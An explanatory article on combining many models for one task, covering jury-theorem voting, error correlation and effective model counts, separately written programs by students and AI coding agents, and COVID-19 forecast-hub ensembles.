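# Many AI models for one task: ensembles, competition and fragmentation, and their effects on capability and safety

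## What can happen when many groups build models for one task

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to do a task, such as forecasting rain or answering written questions. For most such tasks, several groups train models. A weather service, a university and a company may all forecast the same rain using different data and design choices, so their models make somewhat different errors. *Independently trained models* are models that different groups build without joint training. The term describes only how the groups worked, so the models' errors may still be related. Much of the effect of having many models depends on how closely their errors are related.

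Suppose three people sharing a car to the airport check three navigation apps, which estimate 40, 45 and 60 minutes. If they average the estimates and plan for about 48 minutes, they are using an *ensemble*, which combines the outputs of several models by averaging, voting or another rule. If they compare each app's estimates with the actual travel times for a month and keep the most accurate app, they are using *competitive selection*. If each person keeps using the app that came with their phone, the result is *fragmentation*, in which many models for one task exist side by side and nobody combines or properly compares them.

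These outcomes can occur together. Research groups in the ImageNet challenge competed to label photographs correctly. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that several of the best-known entries (AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet) were themselves ensembles of separately trained networks. Selection can also lead to fragmentation. If every hospital in a city runs a careful trial and keeps a different model, each has chosen well by its own standards, but no one in the city knows which model is best.

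### Majority voting

The classic argument for combining judgements is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one model's error on a question does not change the probability that another gets it wrong. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This rises to 94.2% with five such models and 98.0% with nine, and approaches 100% as the number of models grows.

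Adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why. They can overturn the result only if the group had split by a single vote. In that case the other votes cancel out, and the deciding vote is right with probability *p*. The two new voters turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*², and a right one into a wrong one with probability *p* × (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.8 these are 0.128 and 0.032. The difference, 0.096, is the gain from one model's 80% to three models' 89.6%. When *p* is below one half, extra voters make the majority less accurate. Three models that are each right 40% of the time give a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

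The conditions are strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), there must be two options, one of them correct, and the voters must be independent and all have the same chance of being right, above one half. If their chances differ, a bigger group can do worse. For example, when a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, even if their errors are independent, which is less often than the best single model alone.

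Independence is the condition that usually fails. Even when voters never meet, their votes can be correlated through common causes, such as hearing the same misleading witness or learning from the same textbook. Groups that train models on the same public data with the same published methods are in the same position. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a replacement theorem, in which large crowds remain fallible but do better than small ones.

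The replacement holds the common causes fixed. Given everything that the voters share, their remaining errors can be independent. But in some cases the shared evidence is misleading, and each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose nine questions in ten are ordinary and each model gets 87.5% of them right, while the tenth is misleading and each model gets only 12.5% of those right. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall. But a majority of three models is right 86.6% of the time, instead of the 89.6% it would reach if their errors were fully independent. Adding more models can't raise accuracy above 90%, because a large group is almost always wrong on the misleading questions.

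A similar ceiling appears in a model that Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, built for language models, the programs behind chatbots. In it, each model has a hidden score on every question, made up of a part common to all models (roughly, how hard the question is) and a private part, and the model errs when its score falls below a threshold. Adding models washes out the private parts and leaves the common one. If every model has accuracy *α* and the hidden scores have correlation *ρ*, the error of even the best possible combining rule cannot fall below

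Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) / √*ρ* ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, that leaves an error of about 11.7% however many models anyone adds. Turkmen and colleagues also prove the companion result: when errors are independent and there is room for only a few models, the right choice is simply the most accurate ones. Passing over a stronger model for a weaker but different one makes sense only because errors are correlated.

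### Averaging numbers

Many models produce a number instead of a yes or no, and then the natural way to combine them is to average. Here there is an exact accounting identity, the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, made the basis of their work on combining neural networks. It measures error as the squared distance from the true value:

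error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members around their average.

Suppose the true value is 10 and the two forecasts are 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average to 10. The mean forecast is 11, and each forecast is 3 away from it, so the spread, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is 9. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives 10 − 9 = 1, which is the squared error of the mean forecast. The identity holds for any weights that are positive and sum to one. This follows because each forecast's error is its deviation from the average forecast plus the average forecast's own error. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because the weighted deviations sum to zero.

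If the forecasts are instead 12 and 14, the squared errors are again 4 and 16, so each model is as accurate as before. But both forecasts are now too high. Their average is 13, the spread is only 1, and the squared error of the average is 10 − 1 = 9. Averaging beat both models in the earlier pair, but here it does worse than the better model. Since the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average can never exceed the mean squared error of the members. It can still exceed that of the best member, and these two comparisons are often confused in claims for ensembles.

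Anyone can compute the spread without knowing the true answer. Because the members' average error is always at least as large as the spread, wide disagreement is a reliable sign that some of the models are badly wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread to choose training examples. They trained five small networks to copy a simple square-shaped curve, and at each step looked up the correct answer for whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed on most. The ensemble learned the curve markedly better than one trained on examples picked at random. Close agreement doesn't show that the models are right, because they may all have made the same mistake.

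Jeffares and colleagues extended the decomposition from squared error to a wide class of smooth error measures, including the one commonly used to train classifiers. They also tested whether training all the members together, to maximize the accuracy of the combined output, would work better than training them separately. On ImageNet photographs it did worse for all eight network designs they tried. With three DenseNet networks, accuracy dropped from 70.6% to 60.8%. Joint training had pushed some members' outputs in opposite directions, so that the distortions cancelled in the average and looked like useful diversity, but this effect did not carry over to new photographs. The result is some reason to value models from groups that worked separately, though a single team trained all these networks, so it is little evidence of how much rival teams' models differ.

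### The effective number of independent models

It helps to have one figure for how much a pool loses to shared errors. For each model, write 1 for every test question it gets wrong and 0 for every one it gets right. Compute the correlation between every pair of these lists and take the average. The *effective number of independent models* is then

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation),

where *k* is the number of models in the pool. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in one household or village tend to give similar answers. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a short derivation. If every model errs with probability *p*, and every pair of models has error correlation *c*, the share of models that are wrong on a question has variance *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*. With *m* independent models the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) /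 *m*. Set the two equal and solve for *m*.

Ten models with an average correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 10 / 4.6, or about 2.2 independent models. A hundred models with the same correlation are equivalent to about 2.5, and adding more barely raises the number because it can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2.5 here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

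Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and that a pool counted as 3.5 models cannot simply be replaced by three or four models. The constructed example below shows why. Each row describes three models that each answer 80% of questions correctly, and the rows differ only in how the models' errors overlap.

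| How the errors fall | Average correlation | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two models are ever wrong on the same question | −0.25 | 6.0 | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 0 | 3.0 | 89.6% |
| All three are wrong on 10% of questions, and each is wrong alone on another 10% | 0.375 | 1.7 | 90% |
| Exactly two are wrong on 30% of questions, each pair equally often | 0.375 | 1.7 | 70% |
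| All three are always wrong together | 1 | 1.0 | 80% |

Two of the rows have the same correlation and the same effective number, yet the accuracy of their majority votes differs by 20 percentage points. In the row with 70% accuracy, errors come in pairs, so two wrong models outvote the one that is right, and the vote does worse than any member would alone. (Averaging under squared error can never do worse than the average member, but majority voting can.) The *co-failure rate*, the share of cases on which every model in the pool is wrong, is higher in the row with 90% accuracy, at 10% against zero. The effective number measures how much independent evidence the pool's average error rate contains. How well a vote works also depends on the pattern of errors, which somebody has to check against known answers.

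The correlation between models' outputs can overstate how many errors they share, because good models often agree by being right. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), for example, puts the correlation between the outputs of five language models at about 0.52, which would make them worth about 1.6 independent models. But correct answers that the models have in common also raise that figure. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this problem by computing the correlation separately for cases whose true answer is yes and cases whose true answer is no. Pooling the two groups made some of the models look far more correlated than the rest, and the difference disappeared when the groups were separated.

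### Copies, relatives and rivals

Three quite different things go by the name of "many models", and they should not count the same.

Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. Twenty copies of a chatbot may still give twenty different answers to the same question, because a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random. A vote among the copies removes some of that random variation, but every copy has learned the same mistakes. Training the same design again with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) does produce a new model, but perhaps not much new information. When Hossain and colleagues added a second model of this kind to a pool, the effective number of models rose by only 0.11.

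A provider, a company that trains models and offers them to users, typically sells a large model and a small one, and keeps last year's version available. These are separate models and can fail on different questions, but the same staff may have built them from much the same data, and one mistaken policy about what to train on can affect all of them.

Models from different providers come closest to having the independent errors that Condorcet's theorem requires. But rival companies can train on the same public text and read the same research, so a difference in provider is only weak evidence that two models make different errors. Studies disagree on how much the provider matters. Turkmen and colleagues found clearly higher correlations within a provider's family of models than across families, but among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the error correlation was about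 0.40 within one provider and 0.42 across providers. Separate providers also improve availability, because if one company's service goes down or the company withdraws a model, its rivals' models keep running.

### Four questions for every case

The cases in the following sections run from aircraft-style software and epidemic forecasts to chatbots, and each of them faces the same four questions.

1. How independent were the systems? A count of teams or company names does not settle this. The useful evidence is what the groups shared while building and, better, how often their systems failed on the same cases.
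2. Did the combination beat the best single model? Beating the average member is easy and, for averages under squared error, guaranteed. The fair rival is a model that somebody could have picked beforehand, since the one that turns out best in hindsight owes part of its lead to luck.
3. How did anyone identify the best? Competitive selection is only as good as the test behind it. It matters who wrote the test, whether the builders could see it or tune their models to it, and whether the winner kept its lead on new cases.
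4. What changed for safety and oversight? A second model may catch the first one's errors, or it may repeat them and lend them false support. More models also mean more for an overseer to inspect, and rivalry between their makers can improve the care they take or wear it down.

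## Programs written separately by people and by AI coding agents

Software that controls aircraft or trains has to keep working even when it contains a mistake that nobody found in testing. Spare copies of the program don't help, because every copy contains the same mistake. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which N teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to one another. All the versions run on every input, and a voter passes on the majority output.

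If failures are independent, three versions that each fail on one input in a thousand will give a wrong majority on only about three inputs in a million, which is more than 300 times better than a single version for three times the programming. Advocates argued that if two versions almost never made the same mistake, testers could compare their outputs instead of checking results by hand, and each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. A proposal to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists also depended on independent failures.

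By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 was running two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways was using a pair for signalling around Gothenburg. When the two programs disagreed, the aircraft's system disconnected itself and left the job to backup procedures, and the railway's signals turned red. Neither system used voting to choose between outputs. Responding to disagreement in this way works only where there is a safe fallback.

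### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, designed an experiment specifically to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Earlier experiments had either assumed this or could not test it properly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program uses up to 100 radar points to check whether fifteen geometric conditions hold, then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, and one wrong result counted as a failure.

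The students could consult any book but not each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already run several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

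Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so studying at the same university does not explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program that failed on 936 inputs failed on all 323 of those. If the two programs had failed independently, they would have been expected to share only 0.3 failures.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which they do. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for any of the shared mistakes, because an earlier study had used it and they had cleared up its ambiguities.

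Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programmers were students and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several mistakes with the others. The original paper also claims less than people often attribute to it. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that programs fail independently for this one application, and said that an N-version system may be less reliable than theory predicts. They did not say that the method is useless. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, groups of three from the 27 programs, deciding by vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some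 groups were considerably worse than some single programs.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A year before the journal paper appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why people who work separately should still be expected to fail together. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programmers who might have been hired whose program would get *x* wrong. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Now hire two programmers who never meet. On any particular input their failures are independent, so both are wrong with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives

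P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a program receives only two inputs, an easy one 99% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. Every programmer handles the easy input correctly, and one in five gets the hard one wrong. A single program fails on 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% of runs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.002² of runs, or 4 in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.2² of runs, or 400 in a million, a hundred times as many. If one program has failed, the input must have been the hard one, so the chance that the other has failed too is 20% instead of 0.2%.

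Voting still helps here, but much less than it would if the programs failed independently. Using three programs reduces the failure rate from 0.2% to about 0.1%, whereas with independent failures it would fall to 0.0012%. If three programmers in five get the hard input wrong, voting raises the failure rate from 0.6% for a single program to 0.65% for a majority of three, and the rate climbs towards 1% as more versions are added. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a less extreme case, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. The system needed seventeen versions to get below one failure in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the versions failed independently.

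Making the teams work differently might do better than merely keeping them apart. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the argument to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

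Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, two programs, one written with each method, fail together less often than independent programs would, but such methods are hard to find.

Keeping teams apart can also restrict communication that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements, which every version would otherwise inherit. Airbus used separately developed software on its A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because, as Littlewood and colleagues report, it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers.

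### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Only a few industries used the method because writing a program several times was expensive. Coding agents, which combine a language model with tools for writing and running code, have made extra versions much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification, word for word, to 23 combinations of agent software and model. The agent software was Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed and 4 gave wrong answers.

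| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs look better than the 1986 students' programs, but the comparison is not quite fair. According to Shape of Code, agents could not repair programs that failed the acceptance test, so the 2026 pool contains only programs that passed the first time. Human programmers in later experiments also had far lower error rates than the 1986 students.

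The overall figure understates the overlap. Coincident failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with roughly ten times in 1986, and most of that difference comes from one very bad program. It fails so often that its failures would coincide with those of other programs about 85 times by chance alone, out of 115 expected coincidences in total. When Ron and colleagues analysed each language separately, coincidences were 17 to 155 times the expected number.

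Most of the coincident failures come from one geometrical mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three, but many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same for a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, but they can be very different for a flat triangle. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), while the circle through all three has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

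This mistake caused programs in Pascal, Python and Rust to fail on the same 419 inputs. Using different agents did not prevent shared failures either. Among pairs of failing programs from different agent software, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) among pairs from the same agent software.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weak points in the specification. This explanation fits a smaller problem with two angle conditions, where the specification doesn't say which of two angles to compare and the answers diverge after rounding. It is less convincing for the circles, because the condition is whether the points fit inside a circle, and using the circumcircle tests something else.

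### What voting removed

To measure the benefit of voting, Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for voting groups, and 68% of the groups never failed.

The published counts also indicate which failures the voting removed. They fit a pool in which 18 of the 48 programs make the circle mistake and two others share a different mistake on ten inputs. A triple fails if at least two of its members share a mistake. In such a pool, the circle mistake would make 5,406 triples fail and the other mistake would make 46 fail. The total, 5,452, is exactly the number of triples that ever failed.

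On this reconstruction, the average of 387 failures has three parts:

- The circle mistake contributes about 157, and voting reduces this only to 131.
- The other failures of the one very bad program contribute about 209, and voting removes them all.
- Everything else contributes about 21, and voting removes practically all of it.

So the large improvement in the average came mostly from outvoting a single bad program. Voting worked very well against mistakes that only one program made, but it removed only about a sixth of the failures caused by the mistake that many programs shared.

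### Choosing one program instead

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so a program picked at random has a 56% chance of being free of failures. A random triple of programs that vote has a 68% chance. The triple has this advantage only if nobody can tell the good programs from the bad, because voting can't do better than a program that never fails.

The acceptance test's 200 random inputs were too few to reliably reveal the circle mistake, which affects 419 inputs in a million and had only an 8% chance of showing up. About 11,000 random tests would catch it with 99% probability, and running every program on the same tests would expose all 18 programs with the mistake together. The two programs with ten failures each would need about 460,000 tests for the same probability. These numbers are modest by the standards of computer testing, so more thorough random testing would have found programs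 at least as good as most voting triples. Choosing a Codex program beforehand might also have worked, since none of the 11 admitted ones ever failed, but results from one programming problem are weak evidence for always choosing Codex.

Knowing the right answers is harder. Both experiments had a reference program to compare with, but an ordinary project usually has none. Separately written versions are still useful, whatever the vote decides, because a person can investigate the inputs on which they disagree. If three of the 48 programs run side by side, then in 72% of cases some but not all of them have the circle mistake, and they will disagree on the inputs it affects. In more than a third of those cases, two wrong programs would outvote a right one, but working out one such input by hand would reveal the mistake in all the programs that have it. Only about 5% of triples would agree on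 the wrong answer and give no warning.

Repeated testing can make versions of a program more alike, because a shared set of tests removes the same mistakes from every version and leaves the same ones behind. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off between improving each version and keeping the versions diverse.

Testing also can't show that a program is reliable enough for the most safety-critical systems. To be 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, a tester needs about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure, and a target ten times stricter needs ten times as many. Civil aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible amount of testing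 can establish reliability at that level, either for one program or for several that vote. Using several versions may well make such a system safer, but nobody can measure by how much.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

Both versions of the launch-interceptor experiment used a single problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, chosen to be neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages under three styles of instruction, and the study kept only programs that passed three basic tests.

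On ordinary test cases, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and on edge cases (inputs at the limits of what a problem allows) 72% did. The chance baseline treats all the tests in each group as equally hard, so by Eckhardt and Lee's argument, separate programmers would also show some of this excess, and that part isn't a sign that language models are unusually alike. Shared failures limit the benefit of voting whatever their cause. Average reliability, measured by whether a program passes every test for its problem, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for majorities of three and 0.91 for majorities of five.

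Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have gained if the programs had failed independently, and what share of that gain it achieved. Mixing models raised the share but left it well below 100%. Groups of three programs that mixed models achieved 44%, compared with 27% for groups of three from one model. With five programs, the figures were 44% and 24%. Mixing programming languages helped less, and changing the instructions made little difference, even with instructions to find unconventional solutions. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% with three programs and 69% with five.

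A review of about 650 of the faulty programs showed that failures can look more diverse than they are. One problem required programs to work out how values on a grid were connected. On that problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of its layout. The weaker models also shared many simple errors. On another problem, four of them wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models wrote none.

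The problems date from 2021, and some may have been in the models' training data. The twelve models also did not include the largest of their time, so stronger ones might share fewer mistakes. But the strongest model in the study, GPT-OSS, was already hard to improve on by voting. It reached a reliability of 0.98 alone, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97.

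## Epidemic forecasts combined from many teams

Epidemic forecasters predict numbers that anyone can compare with the reported count within weeks, whereas the programs in the launch-interceptor experiments gave yes-or-no answers that had to be checked against a reference program. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. A *forecast hub* collects predictions from many teams in one format, combines them and scores them all. Forecasters of influenza and dengue had already worked this way.

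### Quantiles and the weighted interval score

Each week, every team sends the hub forecasts of the same quantity, such as the number of deaths a state will report in each of the next four weeks. The hub checks the files, combines the valid forecasts into an ensemble and publishes the result. Teams choose their own methods. Some simulate how infection spreads through a population, and others extend recent trends statistically.

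A team sends 23 *quantiles* for each forecast, which are values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. If a team's 5% quantile is 40 deaths and its 95% quantile is 160, it is giving a 90% chance that the count will land between them. The hubs score these forecasts with the *weighted interval score*, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain in detail. Lower scores are better. If an interval should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, its score is

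width of the interval + (2/*α*) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval.

Wider intervals receive a larger penalty, even when they contain the outcome, and the penalty for a miss is larger when the team claimed more confidence. The full score is the sum of the interval scores, each multiplied by *α*/2, plus half the error of the median forecast, all divided by the number of intervals plus one half.

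Suppose two teams expect 100 deaths. The cautious team gives a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 90% interval of 40 to 160. The confident team gives intervals of 95 to 105 and 90 to 110. The state then reports 150 deaths.

| | Weight | Cautious team | Confident team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the median | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 | 40 + 4 × 30 = 160 | 10 + 4 × 45 = 190 |
| 90% interval | 0.05 | 120 + 0 = 120 | 20 + 20 × 40 = 820 |
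| Weighted sum divided by 2.5 | | 28.4 | 45.4 |

If the state had reported 100 deaths, the confident team would have won, with a score of 1.4 against 6.4. Over many forecasts, a team gets its best expected score by reporting what it really believes.

Teams skip some places and weeks, and some weeks are harder to forecast. The hubs therefore compare each pair of models only on forecasts that both made, then convert the results to a relative score on which a naive baseline gets 1. The baseline predicts that last week's count will continue, with an uncertainty range based on past weekly changes.

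### Why the hubs changed from the mean to the median

Both the US hub and a European hub that opened in March 2021 at first combined forecasts by taking the mean of the teams' values at each quantile. As with squared error, the mean's weighted interval score is never worse than the members' average score. But one wildly wrong member can make that average very bad, so the mean can meet this guarantee and still be a bad forecast. If five teams predict 90, 95, 100, 110 and 5,000 deaths, the mean is 1,079, while the median is 100.

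The US hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. The European hub followed a year later, after anomalous forecasts had made its ensemble's intervals extremely wide. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compares both versions over the European hub's whole first year. Lower scores are better, and a baseline that assumes no change scores 1. For deaths one week ahead, the median scored 0.61 and the mean scored 1.81, much worse than the baseline. For cases one week ahead, the mean was slightly better, at 0.61 against 0.64. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* reports a similar advantage for the median in the United States, where it scored 43% better than the mean on cumulative deaths.

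A drawback of the median is that a lone extreme forecast has little effect on it, whether that forecast comes from a programming error or from the only team that has noticed a change in the epidemic.

### What the US and European hubs found

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the US hub's death forecasts over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. It included 28 models, among them the baseline and the ensemble, that had each submitted forecasts in at least 47 of those weeks. The ensemble came first with a relative score of 0.61. The best single model, UMass-MechBayes, scored 0.63, and the next best 0.64. Nine models did no better than the baseline.

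The ensemble beat the best single model, UMass-MechBayes, by only about 3%. Its larger advantage was consistency. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location and the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts, although it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Somebody who had picked UMass-MechBayes at the start would have lost very little accuracy, but would have needed to know which of dozens of models to pick. When Cramer and colleagues divided the period into four phases, only UMass-MechBayes and the ensemble finished in the top three in three of them.

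The European hub collected forecasts of cases and deaths from 48 models, for 32 countries, over the 52 weeks to March 2022. Sherratt and colleagues had enough data to evaluate 29 of the models. The ensemble scored better than 83% of the models' scores for cases and 91% of those for deaths. Its median score relative to the baseline was 0.71, while the median for the participating models was 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the ensemble beat every available model in 26 of the 32 countries for deaths, but in only 12 for cases.

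Case forecasts also worsened more than death forecasts at longer range. The ensemble's median score worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks for cases, and from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths. Many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already ill, and reported cases give some warning of those deaths. But one infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so the number of cases a month ahead depends on several rounds of infection that have not happened yet.

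Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, judged the individual models more harshly. They tested whether events happened as often as 22 models had predicted, using forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead in 2021, all for the same 1,572 outcomes. Sixteen models typically failed, mostly because their intervals were too narrow, and most models did worse than the baseline. The results differ from those of Cramer and colleagues partly because the two studies measured performance differently. The weighted interval score is better for narrow intervals that land near the truth, whereas Colonna and colleagues put far more weight on whether the stated probabilities were right.

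The hub's ensemble also did well on this test, though it failed in 12 of 49 states, compared with the two or three expected by chance. An ensemble that gave more weight to better-performing models failed in none. But Colonna and colleagues calculated those weights from the same outcomes they used for the test, which no organiser would know in advance.

All these results are for one new disease during the pandemic years, when an unusual number of teams were willing to contribute. Even a very simple method can outperform an ensemble when there is a long record of past cases. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* cites forecasts of West Nile virus in the United States, where using the historical average number of cases as the forecast did better than most of the models and their ensemble.

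### How many teams are enough

In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) studied how many volunteer teams an organiser should recruit and whether to keep them all. They used a year of the European hub's forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. Among the models that had submitted forecasts at least half the time, they tested every combination, of any size, whose members had enough weeks in common. They took the median of each combination's forecasts and compared it with the ensemble of all available models.

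Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of combined models from two to four. With few exceptions, combinations of at least four models beat the baseline. Beyond four, accuracy usually levelled off or improved slowly, although it kept improving moderately for deaths in Poland.

Averaging reduces only the part of the error variance that the models don't share. Averaging *k* equally accurate models removes a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of that part, so the gains fade quickly. Two models remove half, four remove three quarters and six remove 83%. The correlation between the models' errors affects how much there is to gain, but not these fractions. Becker and colleagues used medians and a different score, so the calculation is only a rough guide to their results.

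Larger sets also differed less from one another in accuracy. Part of this is automatic, because large sets drawn from the same pool contain mostly the same models. But the differences also shrank with size among small sets, some of which had no members in common. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in several years of US influenza and COVID-19 forecasts. Every ensemble of more than three models beat the baseline. For hospital admissions with influenza, going from four models to seven improved average accuracy by only 2% but cut the spread between the better and worse ensembles (the interquartile range) by 56.5%. Beyond about four models, adding more mainly reduces the risk that a hub has recruited a set of teams whose combined forecast is poor.

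Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from diversity. Sets that mixed simulations of disease spread with statistical models did about as well as sets of one type, and sets whose forecasts were further apart did no better. This can be consistent with the rule that an average's error equals its members' average error minus their spread, because spread helps only if the members stay equally accurate, and a forecast can be far from the others because it is worse. The study also had few sets of a single type to compare, and model type may be a poor measure of how similar two models' errors are.

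### Choosing or weighting the best models

Some small sets of models beat the full ensemble, so Becker and colleagues tested whether an organiser could have identified them at the time. At each forecast date, they ranked the models by their scores over the previous four weeks and kept the best three, five, eight or ten. They combined these by mean or median, weighting the models equally or giving more weight to those with better recent scores.

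None of these methods consistently beat the median of all the models. Averaged over the five countries, most scores were close to the full ensemble's, and selection did worse than the full ensemble more often for deaths than for cases. Weighted ensembles did only slightly better than equally weighted ones. Weighted selection helped most clearly for cases in Poland, but Becker and colleagues found nothing distinctive there and suspect the improvement was due to chance.

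Four weeks of scores are a poor guide to how a model will do next, especially if the epidemic is about to change direction. For example, before a peak in the state of Victoria in August 2020, forecasts from a University of Melbourne model scored 37% worse than Australia's ensemble, but in the weeks after the peak they scored 31% better. Economists have long known that simple averages often match or beat carefully weighted ones, and call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. A common explanation is that errors in estimating the weights cancel out the potential gain from weighting.

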